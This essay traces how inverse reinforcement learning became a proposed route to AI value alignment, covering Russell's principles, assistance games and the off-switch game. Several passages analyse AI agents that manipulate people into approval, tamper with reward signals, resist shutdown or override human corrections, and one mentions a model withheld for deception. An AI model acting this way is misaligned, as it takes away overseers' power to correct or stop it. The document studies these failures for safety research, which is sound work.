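| Ask, then decide | 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.985 |
| Talk the owner into a yes, if the agent counts every yes as proof | 2 |
| Talk the owner into a yes, if the agent gives such a yes no weight | 0.98 |

The agent will ask first as long as the penalty for asking is less than about 1, which is better than going straight through. But if it counts every yes as proof, it does even better by manipulating the owner. Armstrong (2015), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out when some kinds of value-learning agent have this incentive and described an "indifferent" agent that lacks it.

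Dewey left the designer to supply both the pool of utility functions and the rule P(U | h), which gives the probability of each utility function given the evidence. Almost all of the difficulty is in specifying that rule, because it determines what a purchase, a complaint or a smile indicates about what a person wants. The formula works the same way whether the rule is good or terrible.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir published four years before Dewey's paper, offers a suitable rule. Its posterior over reward functions can replace P(U | h), so that the value learner's evidence is human behaviour. This substitution assumes that people choose in the way the model describes.

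### IRL enters the research agendas

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the value-learning problem to a much larger readership and reviewed several indirect ways of giving a machine its goals. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a solution to the problem "vital" in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of very advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (January 2015) announced a fuller treatment of the problem, the last of six reports on the agenda.

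In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) first explains why writing the goal by hand is likely to fail. Someone who tells a very capable machine to cure cancer has not ruled out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had suggested training a program to recognise happy faces and voices, then building a system to produce as much of that happiness as possible. Soares objects that such a system would mostly manufacture cheap animatronic figures that look happy, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. If a designer forbade the figures, the system would still maximise the same measure of happiness by the next-best method, such as drugging people.

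Soares then considers learning from labelled examples, much as a program learns to recognise cats. A designer might give high ratings to scenes of happy people and low ratings to scenes of suffering. These labels don't settle whether a machine that looks happy counts as a happy person, and the designer may never think to include such a machine in the examples. The labels can also lose their meaning when the system's model of the world changes. In Soares's example, programmers train a system to make diamond, which they define by how carbon atoms bond. The system later adopts a model of physics that contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no carbon atoms.

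IRL may offer a way around the first of these difficulties. A system with a good enough model of people could work out that they care more about whether a happy-looking thing has a brain than about the breeze nearby. Soares describes a "do what I mean" design, which labels part of the system's world model as the operator, extracts the operator's preferences from it and rates outcomes by those preferences. He treats Ng and Russell's IRL as one version of this design and writes that further work on it "may also be a good start".

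The doubt Soares records is about what the operator can see. Suppose the operator has a friend who needs to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on the operator. If it reports in both cases that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it, the operator may prefer what they observe in the second case, though few people would if they knew the truth.

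Ng and Russell define the reward on states of the world, so it could include the friend's safety, but this is hard to infer from watching a deceived operator. The operator is equally content whether or not the friend is safe, so a program that assumes the operator knows the true state would conclude that the friend's safety doesn't matter to them. This is why Russell's 1998 statement of the problem included measurements of the agent's sensory inputs. Leaving these measurements out rarely mattered in the helicopter and driving projects, because the demonstrators could see most of what they were reacting to.

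In 2015, Russell and Dewey became co-authors, with Tegmark, of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an *AI Magazine* article that accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) separate verification from validity. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, given some assumptions about its environment. Validity means that a system that meets those requirements doesn't also do things nobody wanted. They point out that one cannot verify the requirements themselves, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check them against. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has the same limit, since it takes the designer's features as given.

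Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could write down the requirements for systems that act across many domains. Even a literal encoding of a body of law was far beyond the methods of the time, and it would have worked badly, since legislators rely on people to interpret laws sensibly. They therefore recommended research on systems that acquire values while running, and gave IRL as their first example. They spent one sentence on it, saying that IRL "may offer a viable approach" to inferring the preferences of a "rational or nearly rational actor". The doubt lies in the assumption of rationality, and they also mentioned learning under other models of how people think, as well as methods modelled on the way people acquire ethical values.

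IRL had an advantage over these alternatives because algorithms for it already existed and robots had used them. It also had a prominent advocate in Stuart Russell, who won a grant of $342,727 for work centred on a cooperative extension of IRL (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* then offered this extension as a formal definition of the whole value-alignment problem. These advantages are enough to explain why IRL became the leading technical candidate, but they were not new evidence that the method could learn human values.

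### Smaller jobs for IRL in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) were more interested in accidents that researchers could already study in existing systems. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. They propose IRL or its cooperative extension for three purposes, none of which involves learning everything people value.

Amodei and colleagues discuss the problem of avoiding side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path if that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but not for every possible kind of damage. A robot that understood the interests of the people around it would not need a separate penalty for each, and they suggest cooperative IRL as one approach. They add that practical systems with a rich enough model of people were still a long way off.

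Another is to protect the reward from the agent. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may close its eyes, and one whose reward depends on human feedback may try to influence the humans. Amodei and colleagues suggest learning a fixed reward function beforehand, for instance by applying IRL to recorded trajectories, so that the agent's later actions can't alter it. They acknowledge that this also prevents the agent from correcting the reward. In the door example, an agent with fixed beliefs would have no reason to persuade the owner to say yes, but it would also have no reason to seek an honest answer, so it would go straight through and accept the 1% chance of disaster.

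Soares had raised a version of this problem. A system that keeps learning may have reason to change its operator's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Forbidding it to affect the operator would not solve this, because even a clarifying question affects the operator. The robotics projects had largely avoided the problem because their demonstrators finished their recordings or gave their corrections under the engineers' supervision, and the robots had no means of persuading anyone.

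The third proposal uses demonstrations to make exploration safer. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions with unknown results, and a helicopter that does this may crash. Demonstrations can provide a reasonable starting policy, and the designer can then limit how far the agent strays from it. This is the most modest of the three proposals and the closest to what roboticists had already done. It requires demonstrations, but the reward inferred from them doesn't have to be the true one.

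A second MIRI agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), appeared the same year. It discusses IRL as a way to imitate people, with the goal of having a machine do what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. IRL might help by learning the reward that the human is approximately maximising.

Taylor and colleagues cite the autonomous helicopter as evidence that IRL works, calling it a successful application with human-level performance. The helicopter did fly that well, but little of its success was due to IRL, because Abbeel, Coates and Ng set the reward by hand. The walking robot and the off-road vehicle would have been much better examples.

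Taylor and colleagues nevertheless warn that IRL "may not scale safely". It assumes that demonstrators are maximising a reward, whereas real people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". They credit Owain Evans and colleagues with a start on this problem, and Christiano was making a related objection about human error at about the same time. They also worry that, to imitate an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a machine might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to build than a machine that designs engines.

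### Ambitious and narrow value learning

These proposals differ greatly in how much the machine has to learn. In 2015, Paul Christiano named the two ends of this range in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*.

**Ambitious value learning** aims at a full account of what people want, including over the very long term. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, a machine that had succeeded at this could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. It might also pursue plans quite unlike its user's own if it judged that those plans would better serve the user's real aims. A later essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines the term more technically as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise, and notes that this is closely related to IRL.

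In **narrow value learning**, a machine tries to learn the subgoals of whatever its user is doing. It might learn, for instance, that the user is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing others. It may correct mistakes the user would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't replace the user's plans with wildly different ones.

Christiano had the impression that safety researchers mostly had the ambitious version in mind, while practically minded researchers were thinking of the narrow one. An obvious problem with the ambitious version is that people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about what they want, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, so in such cases there may be no single answer for the machine to learn. The machine would also have to extend people's answers to technologies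 and kinds of creature that nobody has encountered. Christiano thought it was unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power.

The narrow version is easier, but it may not be enough, because a very capable machine could make long-term plans far better than any human's, and its users will eventually want it to. Christiano still thought that safety researchers had dismissed the narrow version too quickly. People have subgoals such as keeping control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding the world better, and a machine could use its full abilities to pursue these without knowing what its users ultimately want. It could also help them think through what they want with fewer errors, or carry out complicated plans one short-term goal at a time.

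Much of this defence depends on the machine's ability to learn a concept like "meaningful control" well enough to act on it in unfamiliar circumstances. Christiano expected it to keep collecting data and asking its users questions as circumstances changed. It would need to do so because subgoals go out of date. The driver at the office junction may hate the jam only because dinner is waiting at home, so the penalty that IRL inferred is wrong on an evening when the driver has already eaten. Learning a reward was originally attractive because the reward should still apply when the surroundings change, but a person's subgoals carry over much less well than the reasons behind them.

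The robotics methods resembled narrow value learning. Each robot learned how to do a task that its engineers had already chosen, and its reward covered footholds or patches of ground. The taxi study came closest to learning what people wanted for themselves, but the drivers' destinations were given and the model learned only their route preferences. Mathematically, however, IRL looks ambitious, because it returns a reward function to maximise and nothing in the equations limits that function to lanes and collisions. Safety researchers could therefore describe a much larger project in the same terms, although IRL's successes had all come from narrow tasks.

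### Two meanings of "learn the reward"

The meaning of "value learning" had changed in four ways by 2016. The comparison is with the ambitious version because the difference is greatest there.

| | In a robotics paper | In a safety agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Weights or costs on features that engineers chose | What people want, including things they cannot state or have never demonstrated |
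| Scope | One task, on one kind of machine | Any situation that a powerful system may enter or bring about |
| Use | A step towards a controller that engineers test and can replace | The objective of a system that acts by itself, perhaps when people can no longer correct it |
| Standard of success | About as good as the demonstrator on average, or choices that match the demonstrator's | Close to the best available by people's own values, with no serious mistakes |

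The change in standard is easiest to see as a pair of inequalities. Let V be the value of a policy under the person's true reward. Abbeel and Ng's standard is

V(π) ≥ V(π_E) − ε, in the environment of the demonstrations

where π_E is the expert's policy. An ambitious value learner has to meet a different one:

V_M(π_M) ≥ max V_M(π) − ε, in every environment M that the system may enter or create

π_M is the policy that is best in M according to the learned reward, and the maximum is over all policies. A learned reward can meet the first standard perfectly and miss the second by an arbitrarily large amount. In the earlier world with states A and B, a learner that infers rewards of 0 and 1 when the true ones are −100 and −99 behaves perfectly until state C, worth 0, becomes reachable. It then stays in B, which is worth −990 to the person over time, while leaving would have been worth −99.

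Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of roughly the second kind, such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." One method they discuss, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a human. At the rebuilt office junction, where the right turn is now a cul-de-sac, the new slip road is the best route under every jam penalty that fits the driver's record, so the learner takes it. If the council lengthens the ring road instead, the best route depends on which of those penalties is used, so the learner asks.

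This is the caution one would want, but Taylor and colleagues point out two limits. Efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. For example, the driver may have always turned right to stop at a bakery, which now stands in the cul-de-sac. If every hypothesis is about jams, they will all agree on the slip road, and the learner will drive past the bakery without asking.

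## Stuart Russell's argument for machines uncertain about their objective

Stuart Russell built a safety programme around a machine that is uncertain about what people want and is designed to consult them. He had posed IRL in 1998 with animals and economics in mind, and by his own account connected it with the dangers of AI only in 2014.

Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that Russell was on sabbatical in Paris, riding the metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that the purpose of AI should be to improve the overall quality of human experience. He still had to work out how a machine could know what this was. A few months later he discussed IRL with Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, and saw that machines unsure of what people prefer "could do some kind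 of inverse reinforcement learning to learn more". In spring 2014, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article warning against complacency about superintelligent machines.

His grant from the Future of Life Institute, for a cooperative extension of IRL, paid for the first research. The project summary, which Kumar reproduces, warns against reading behaviour too literally: people have not cured cancer, but a machine shouldn't conclude that they don't care about it. In spring 2016 Russell taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI", and that summer the Open Philanthropy Project gave over $5.5 million for a Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. His slides for a talk that year, *AI: The Story So Far*, already contain the three ideas that his book *Human Compatible* (2019) presents as principles:

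1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The slides use "values" where the book uses "preferences", and call behaviour the "best" source rather than the ultimate one. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines preferences broadly, as a ranking of complete futures and of gambles between them. The preferences remain the person's own, so a robot that watches someone's morning routine should learn that coffee matters to that person and make some, without coming to want coffee itself.

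### The case against fixed objectives

Russell argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective does harm if the objective is wrong. His usual illustration is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat. A robotics engineer would switch the machine off and correct the objective, but Russell argues that almost any objective gives the machine a reason to prevent this, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine only has to work out that being switched off would stop it from finishing the job, which doesn't require an instinct for self-preservation.

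Andrew Ng, Russell's co-author on the 2000 paper, did not think this was worth working on. In 2015, as chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In his 2016 slides, Russell lists the comparison, without naming anyone, among the "reasons not to pay attention". He replies that the world is behaving more like someone who spends billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. He also asks when people should start to worry about an asteroid due in 2066.

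Ng and Russell disagreed about priorities, and their joint work on IRL doesn't settle the matter. Ng's comparison depends on there being time to deal with the danger once it is closer. Russell's reply depends on a solution taking a long time to find, which is plausible, but the asteroid example doesn't show it. Russell didn't think the danger was imminent either. As late as 2022, he wrote that general-purpose AI was not close and still needed conceptual breakthroughs.

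The next premise is that people cannot write their objectives down completely. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford roboticist, told Quanta Magazine that anyone asked what they want from a self-driving car will say "collision avoidance". But very cautious cars drive slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick, and Sadigh has often been stuck behind one that stopped for something like a plastic bag.

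An engineer could reasonably respond that objectives improve when someone notices an omission, such as the plastic bag, and adds a term for it. Russell accepts that fixed objectives work within a narrow scope, and treats them as a special case of his own model, suitable when people can specify everything relevant that the machine can affect. A laboratory robot that can only roll to the lift and greet visitors can do little that its designers didn't anticipate. His premise is therefore about what happens as the scope grows, and the driving stories support only part of it. They are good evidence that lists of preferences are incomplete, but the mistakes in the stories were visible and correctable.

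### Whose preferences, and why uncertainty helps

On the question of whose preferences a machine should aim at, Russell proposes that it learn what each person prefers and work for all of them. A common criticism is that he would install a single set of values in every machine. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replies that nobody he knows of in the field believes in one universal set, and that trying to put values into a machine would be a mistake.

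This is a problem when people enjoy others' suffering. Russell's slides for a 2019 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, propose to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy, so that the machine gives those preferences no weight. Most people would probably agree about sadism, but excluding it is a moral judgement that a machine could not learn from watching sadists, so a designer has to supply it. The programme is therefore less neutral about values than the reply in Noema implies.

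Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or those the same person has in 2035, and he shares Soares's worry that it might gradually mould people to be easier to please. He suggests that machines could learn "meta-preferences", or preferences about how one's preferences change. However, people who have been moulded may approve of the moulding, so the same problem arises with meta-preferences.

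The second principle faces a mathematical objection. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about average rewards implies that a designer could give the machine the average as a fixed objective and ignore the uncertainty. Russell agrees that this works when nothing will reduce the uncertainty. It fails when the machine can learn more while it acts, as in the earlier example of the door, where asking the owner first was better than going straight through. A machine that has replaced its uncertainty with the average has no reason to ask. By the same reasoning, an uncertain machine has a motive to let people switch it off, since their decision to do so is information about what they want.

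A machine this unsure can still act. Russell's 2019 slides consider a robot told to fetch coffee. The instruction suggests that the person values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have guessed, other things being equal. The robot may have no idea how the person feels about the furniture, the cat or the neighbours, but it can fetch the coffee without knowing, as long as it leaves them as they are.

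The objection to the third principle is that behaviour is poor evidence of what people want. Somebody who loses at chess has made at least one losing move, and a machine that assumed perfect play would conclude that the loser wanted to lose. People also pursue goals within larger goals. Someone typing a word may be writing the introduction to an essay that serves some longer plan, and an observer who doesn't know this can make little sense of the keystrokes. Russell's answer is that the machine must model how people actually think. In the slides for his 2017 talk, also called *Provably Beneficial AI*, he describes humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous". He accepts the objection and treats it as a research problem, one that IRL's successes in robotics had not solved.

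### From demonstrations to an unbroken vase

In the robotics papers, behaviour meant a recorded flight or a corrected footstep. In *If We Succeed*, it includes choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures. Speech counts because saying something is an act. Russell told Kumar that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, but "not ground truth", so a sensible robot would have asked Midas about his wish before granting it.

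In his 2017 slides, Russell treats the reward signal as a human action that gives the machine evidence about the true reward. This offers an answer to Dewey's worry that an agent would seize control of the signal. A machine that produced the signal itself would learn nothing from it and would lose a source of information.

The broadest extension treats the way people have arranged their surroundings as evidence of what they want. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a robot that Alice has asked to go to a purple door. As in the example from Amodei and colleagues, a vase stands on the shortest route, and the robot's stated reward doesn't account for it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be surprising if she didn't care about it.

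Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this into a calculation. It treats the room as the robot finds it, s₀, as the last frame of a demonstration that nobody recorded. For a candidate set of reward weights θ, it computes

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), summing over every history τ of T steps that ends in s₀

and adjusts θ to make this probability as high as possible. The probability of each history comes from maximum causal entropy IRL, so the method assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational.

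Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and that on each crossing she had a 1 in 2 chance of walking through the vase if she is indifferent to it, or a 1 in 20 chance if she cares about it. The probability that the vase is still intact is then 1 in 1,024 if she is indifferent and about 60% if she cares, so finding it intact multiplies the odds that she cares by about 613. Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence of what she cares about, because vases get dusty unless someone cleans them, and so most reward functions would lead to a dusty vase.

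If the vase were instead in a far corner, an indifferent Alice would bump into it once in a thousand crossings. It would then survive ten crossings 99% of the time, so its survival is almost no evidence that she cares about it. Shah and Krasheninnikov built a test room like this to show the limitation. It matters for safety because people have never needed to protect many of the things that a powerful machine could destroy.

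The algorithm also needs an accurate model of how the world works, and they tested it only in small grids where it had one. This requirement matters a great deal outside a grid. Cancer persists because nobody knows how to get rid of it, but a machine that overestimated what people can do would infer that they don't mind it. Russell's grant summary warned against this mistake.

Combining the inferred reward with an instruction is difficult too. If Alice's room is a mess, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy it, even when she has asked it to. Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally have the robot ask her about such conflicts, but in their tests they added the two rewards, with a weight they chose.

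Russell generalises from the vase example to argue that machines should leave things alone by default. People have been acting on their preferences for a long time, so the world already roughly reflects those preferences, and most arbitrary changes would make it worse. This is a good rule for a robot fetching coffee but a weaker one for decisions about institutions, which may survive because they suit the people with the power to change them.

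### What "provably beneficial" means

Russell's name for the goal is "provably beneficial" AI. In an interview with de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, he said that his principles are not laws for robots to obey but "guarantees that the software is beneficial to you". The 2017 slides are more careful. They call for a formal problem F, which the machine is assumed to solve arbitrarily well, and a "desired theorem" that the person is better off with the machine than without it:

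E[U | person with machine] ≥ E[U | person alone]

U is the person's own utility, and E is an average over what might happen. *If We Succeed* reports that a version of this theorem holds for assistance games, in which the machine shares the person's reward without knowing what that reward is. The proof depends on several assumptions.

| About | Assumption | A case outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Knows the reward and usually acts on it | A voter who has been misled about a policy |
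| The machine's prior | Gives the true reward some probability and is not badly skewed | A driver who turns right for a bakery, when every candidate reward is about jams |
| The machine's reasoning | Solves the stated problem as well as anyone could | A machine that in fact pursues some other goal |

Researchers have relaxed the assumption about the person, for example by studying people who are imperfectly rational or don't know their own preferences. The prior is harder to fix. Russell's slides for a 2017 workshop, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, list as an open question what safety margin a robot needs when it may be unaware of some things people value. The bakery is a small example of such an omission, which nothing in the machine's calculation would reveal.

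The inequality is also a modest guarantee. It means that the person does no worse on average, which allows serious mistakes as long as gains elsewhere outweigh them. Paul Christiano told Quanta Magazine that Russell and his colleagues had clarified what behaviour researchers should be aiming at, which seems about right. They specified a behaviour, and the theorem applies to a real machine only if the machine meets that specification.

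### Russell on language models

*If We Succeed* predicted that within a decade AI would return from end-to-end deep learning to systems built from separate, understandable parts, using logic and probability. Such systems would have suited Russell's programme, because a designer could write down and inspect the prior over human preferences. Developers focused on large language models instead. In written testimony that CHAI published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell called these models opaque because nobody knows the principles on which they work internally. If so, nobody can say which formal problem F a language model is solving, so the theorem can't be applied to it.

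Language models avoid Russell's original complaint in one respect. In a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he says that developers train them to imitate people, not to optimise a fixed objective, but he thinks this has made matters worse. People act on goals, so the simplest way for a system to imitate them may be to acquire goals of its own. A system using IRL would treat a person's wish for coffee or power as a fact about that person, whereas one trained to imitate people may acquire the wish itself. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show which goals a model acquires or how firmly it pursues them.

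In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, he also said that he first used the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014 and now regrets it, because it makes people think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He considers that unattainable, which is consistent with his second principle. The title of his own grant also included the term "value alignment".

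A month later he complained that developers train chatbots to please users, so the chatbots may tell people what they want to hear even when it is false. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he still wants systems to remain uncertain about their goals. He also wants systems to put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's when they lack information, a rule that the three principles don't contain.

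His other proposals in 2026 do not depend on the machine's motives. He wants governments to certify models before release, as they do passenger aircraft, and he wants a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. The code is meant for machines that, unlike those built on his principles, would have no reason of their own to accept being switched off.

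## Assistance games: why learning a person's reward differs from serving it

Russell's claim that a machine could have its own reason to accept an off switch comes from a model he developed at Berkeley with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies two faults in the obvious way to use IRL for safety, which is to have a robot watch a person, infer the person's reward function and then maximise it. First, the robot would come to want the person's coffee for itself, which Russell's first principle rules out. Second, standard IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot sits on the hotplate too long. Teaching needs a different model, in which the person knows that the robot is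 learning and both can act to make the learning easier.

### One reward, known to one player

An assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is an MDP with two players, a person (H) and a robot (R). Its formal definition is the tuple

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The table explains each part with the paper's example of a robot that helps someone make office supplies. The person acts first, and then the robot works alone.

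| Symbol | Meaning | Office supplies |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | How many paperclips and staples the person owns, and the round |
| A_H, A_R | Actions open to the person and the robot | The person makes 2 items in any mix; the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each |
| T | Chances of each next state, given both actions | The new items always join the stock |
| Θ | Possible values of the hidden parameter θ | Any number from 0 to 1 |
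| R | The reward that both players receive, given θ | θ per paperclip and 1 − θ per staple |
| P₀ | The prior over starting states and θ, which both players know | Every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so both rounds count in full |

Only the person knows θ at the start. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. They earn the same reward, but the robot never observes it, so it has to learn about θ from the person's actions. In the best solutions, the person teaches and the robot learns because both earn more when the robot knows θ, although the game's definition requires neither. Fern and colleagues studied a similar problem in 2014, but they treated the person as part of the environment, which gives the person no reason to teach.

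Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player's best action can depend on everything the other may have seen. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. The game could be run by a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. In each round, the coordinator would give the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make staples if θ is below 0.4". The coordinator is then the only decision-maker, and its problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP where part of the state is hidden. With 100 world states and 500 possible rewards, the POMDP has 50,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

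The POMDP may still be hard to solve. With three actions for the person and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from. The calculation also assumes that both players follow the coordinator's plan, but nobody can program a person to follow it.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert demonstration earns the most immediate reward, so here the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects an expert learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the person likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

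In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The person therefore has a reason not to act like an expert, even though the robot's inference depends on the assumption that they will. LittleDog's engineers had already used roughly this way of teaching when they corrected single footsteps, which gave the robot more information about footholds than a complete path did.

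Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested this on a simulated grid. During the first half of each game, a demonstrator steered the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then started from a random square and acted on the reward it had inferred by maximum-entropy IRL. They drew 500 sets of reward weights at random and compared two demonstrators on each, using either 3 or 10 features. One demonstrator was an expert that simply maximised its reward. The other was a teacher that chose the path τ with the highest value of

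φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) denotes the feature totals along the path τ, φ_θ denotes the totals the robot would expect from someone with reward weights θ, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be informative.

The teacher did better on all three measures: the value the robot lost by not knowing the true reward, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the behaviour each reward implied (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). In a map with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. The teacher visited both. The teacher did best when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour, since a robot that expects perfect choices can't distinguish the many rewards that share an optimal path. However, both demonstrators were programs, and the teacher was designed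 around the robot's learning algorithm, which few human teachers would know.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same approach to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an act but doesn't know U, the act's value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person's decision.

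| Robot's choice | Person presses the switch | Person lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows U and never errs would allow the good act and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot should therefore leave the off switch working and let the person decide, even though it thinks the act is probably good.

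Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1, and the robot does better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press of the switch to a lightning strike, which also gives no information about whether the act is good.

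Let p be the robot's confidence that the act is good, where p is at least 0.5. With these stakes, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p. The robot should therefore defer if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Acting | Deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time |
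|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is certain the act is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a person who never makes mistakes, and does worse by deferring to one who can. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

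For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the act proceed, and a correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decision responds strongly to U. The second is what corrections would cost if the person made them at random.

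A designer could encourage deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but a robot that can't tell good actions from bad ones will often propose the wrong one. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot stops deferring

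The off-switch game lasts one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on a forum for AI safety research, examines what happens without these conditions. (A corrigible machine is one that cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off.) Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible acts, worth −1 and 1. If it proposes the bad one, the person may tell it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the act is bad, but it does better by staying on and proposing the other. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, because a person who still chooses "shut down" presumably thinks that neither act is worth doing.

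Longer plans are also harder for people to judge, and a robot that expects more mistakes from them has less reason to defer. Splitting plans into small steps helps, but a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug would be nearly useless. If answering takes the person any effort, the robot's best policy will sometimes be to act without asking.

A mistake in the robot's own model is more serious. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives an example in which θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the person. A safe act is worth 1, and a risky act is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and computes 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky act whatever θ is, so nothing it learns about θ from the person's orders will stop it, even an order to shut down. In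 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5, and the most the person can gain in any game is 2, so the person would be better off without the robot.

Carey notes that a wrong prior could easily cause the same problem. In the table above, a robot that is 99% confident overrides a person who errs 5% of the time, whether or not its confidence is justified.

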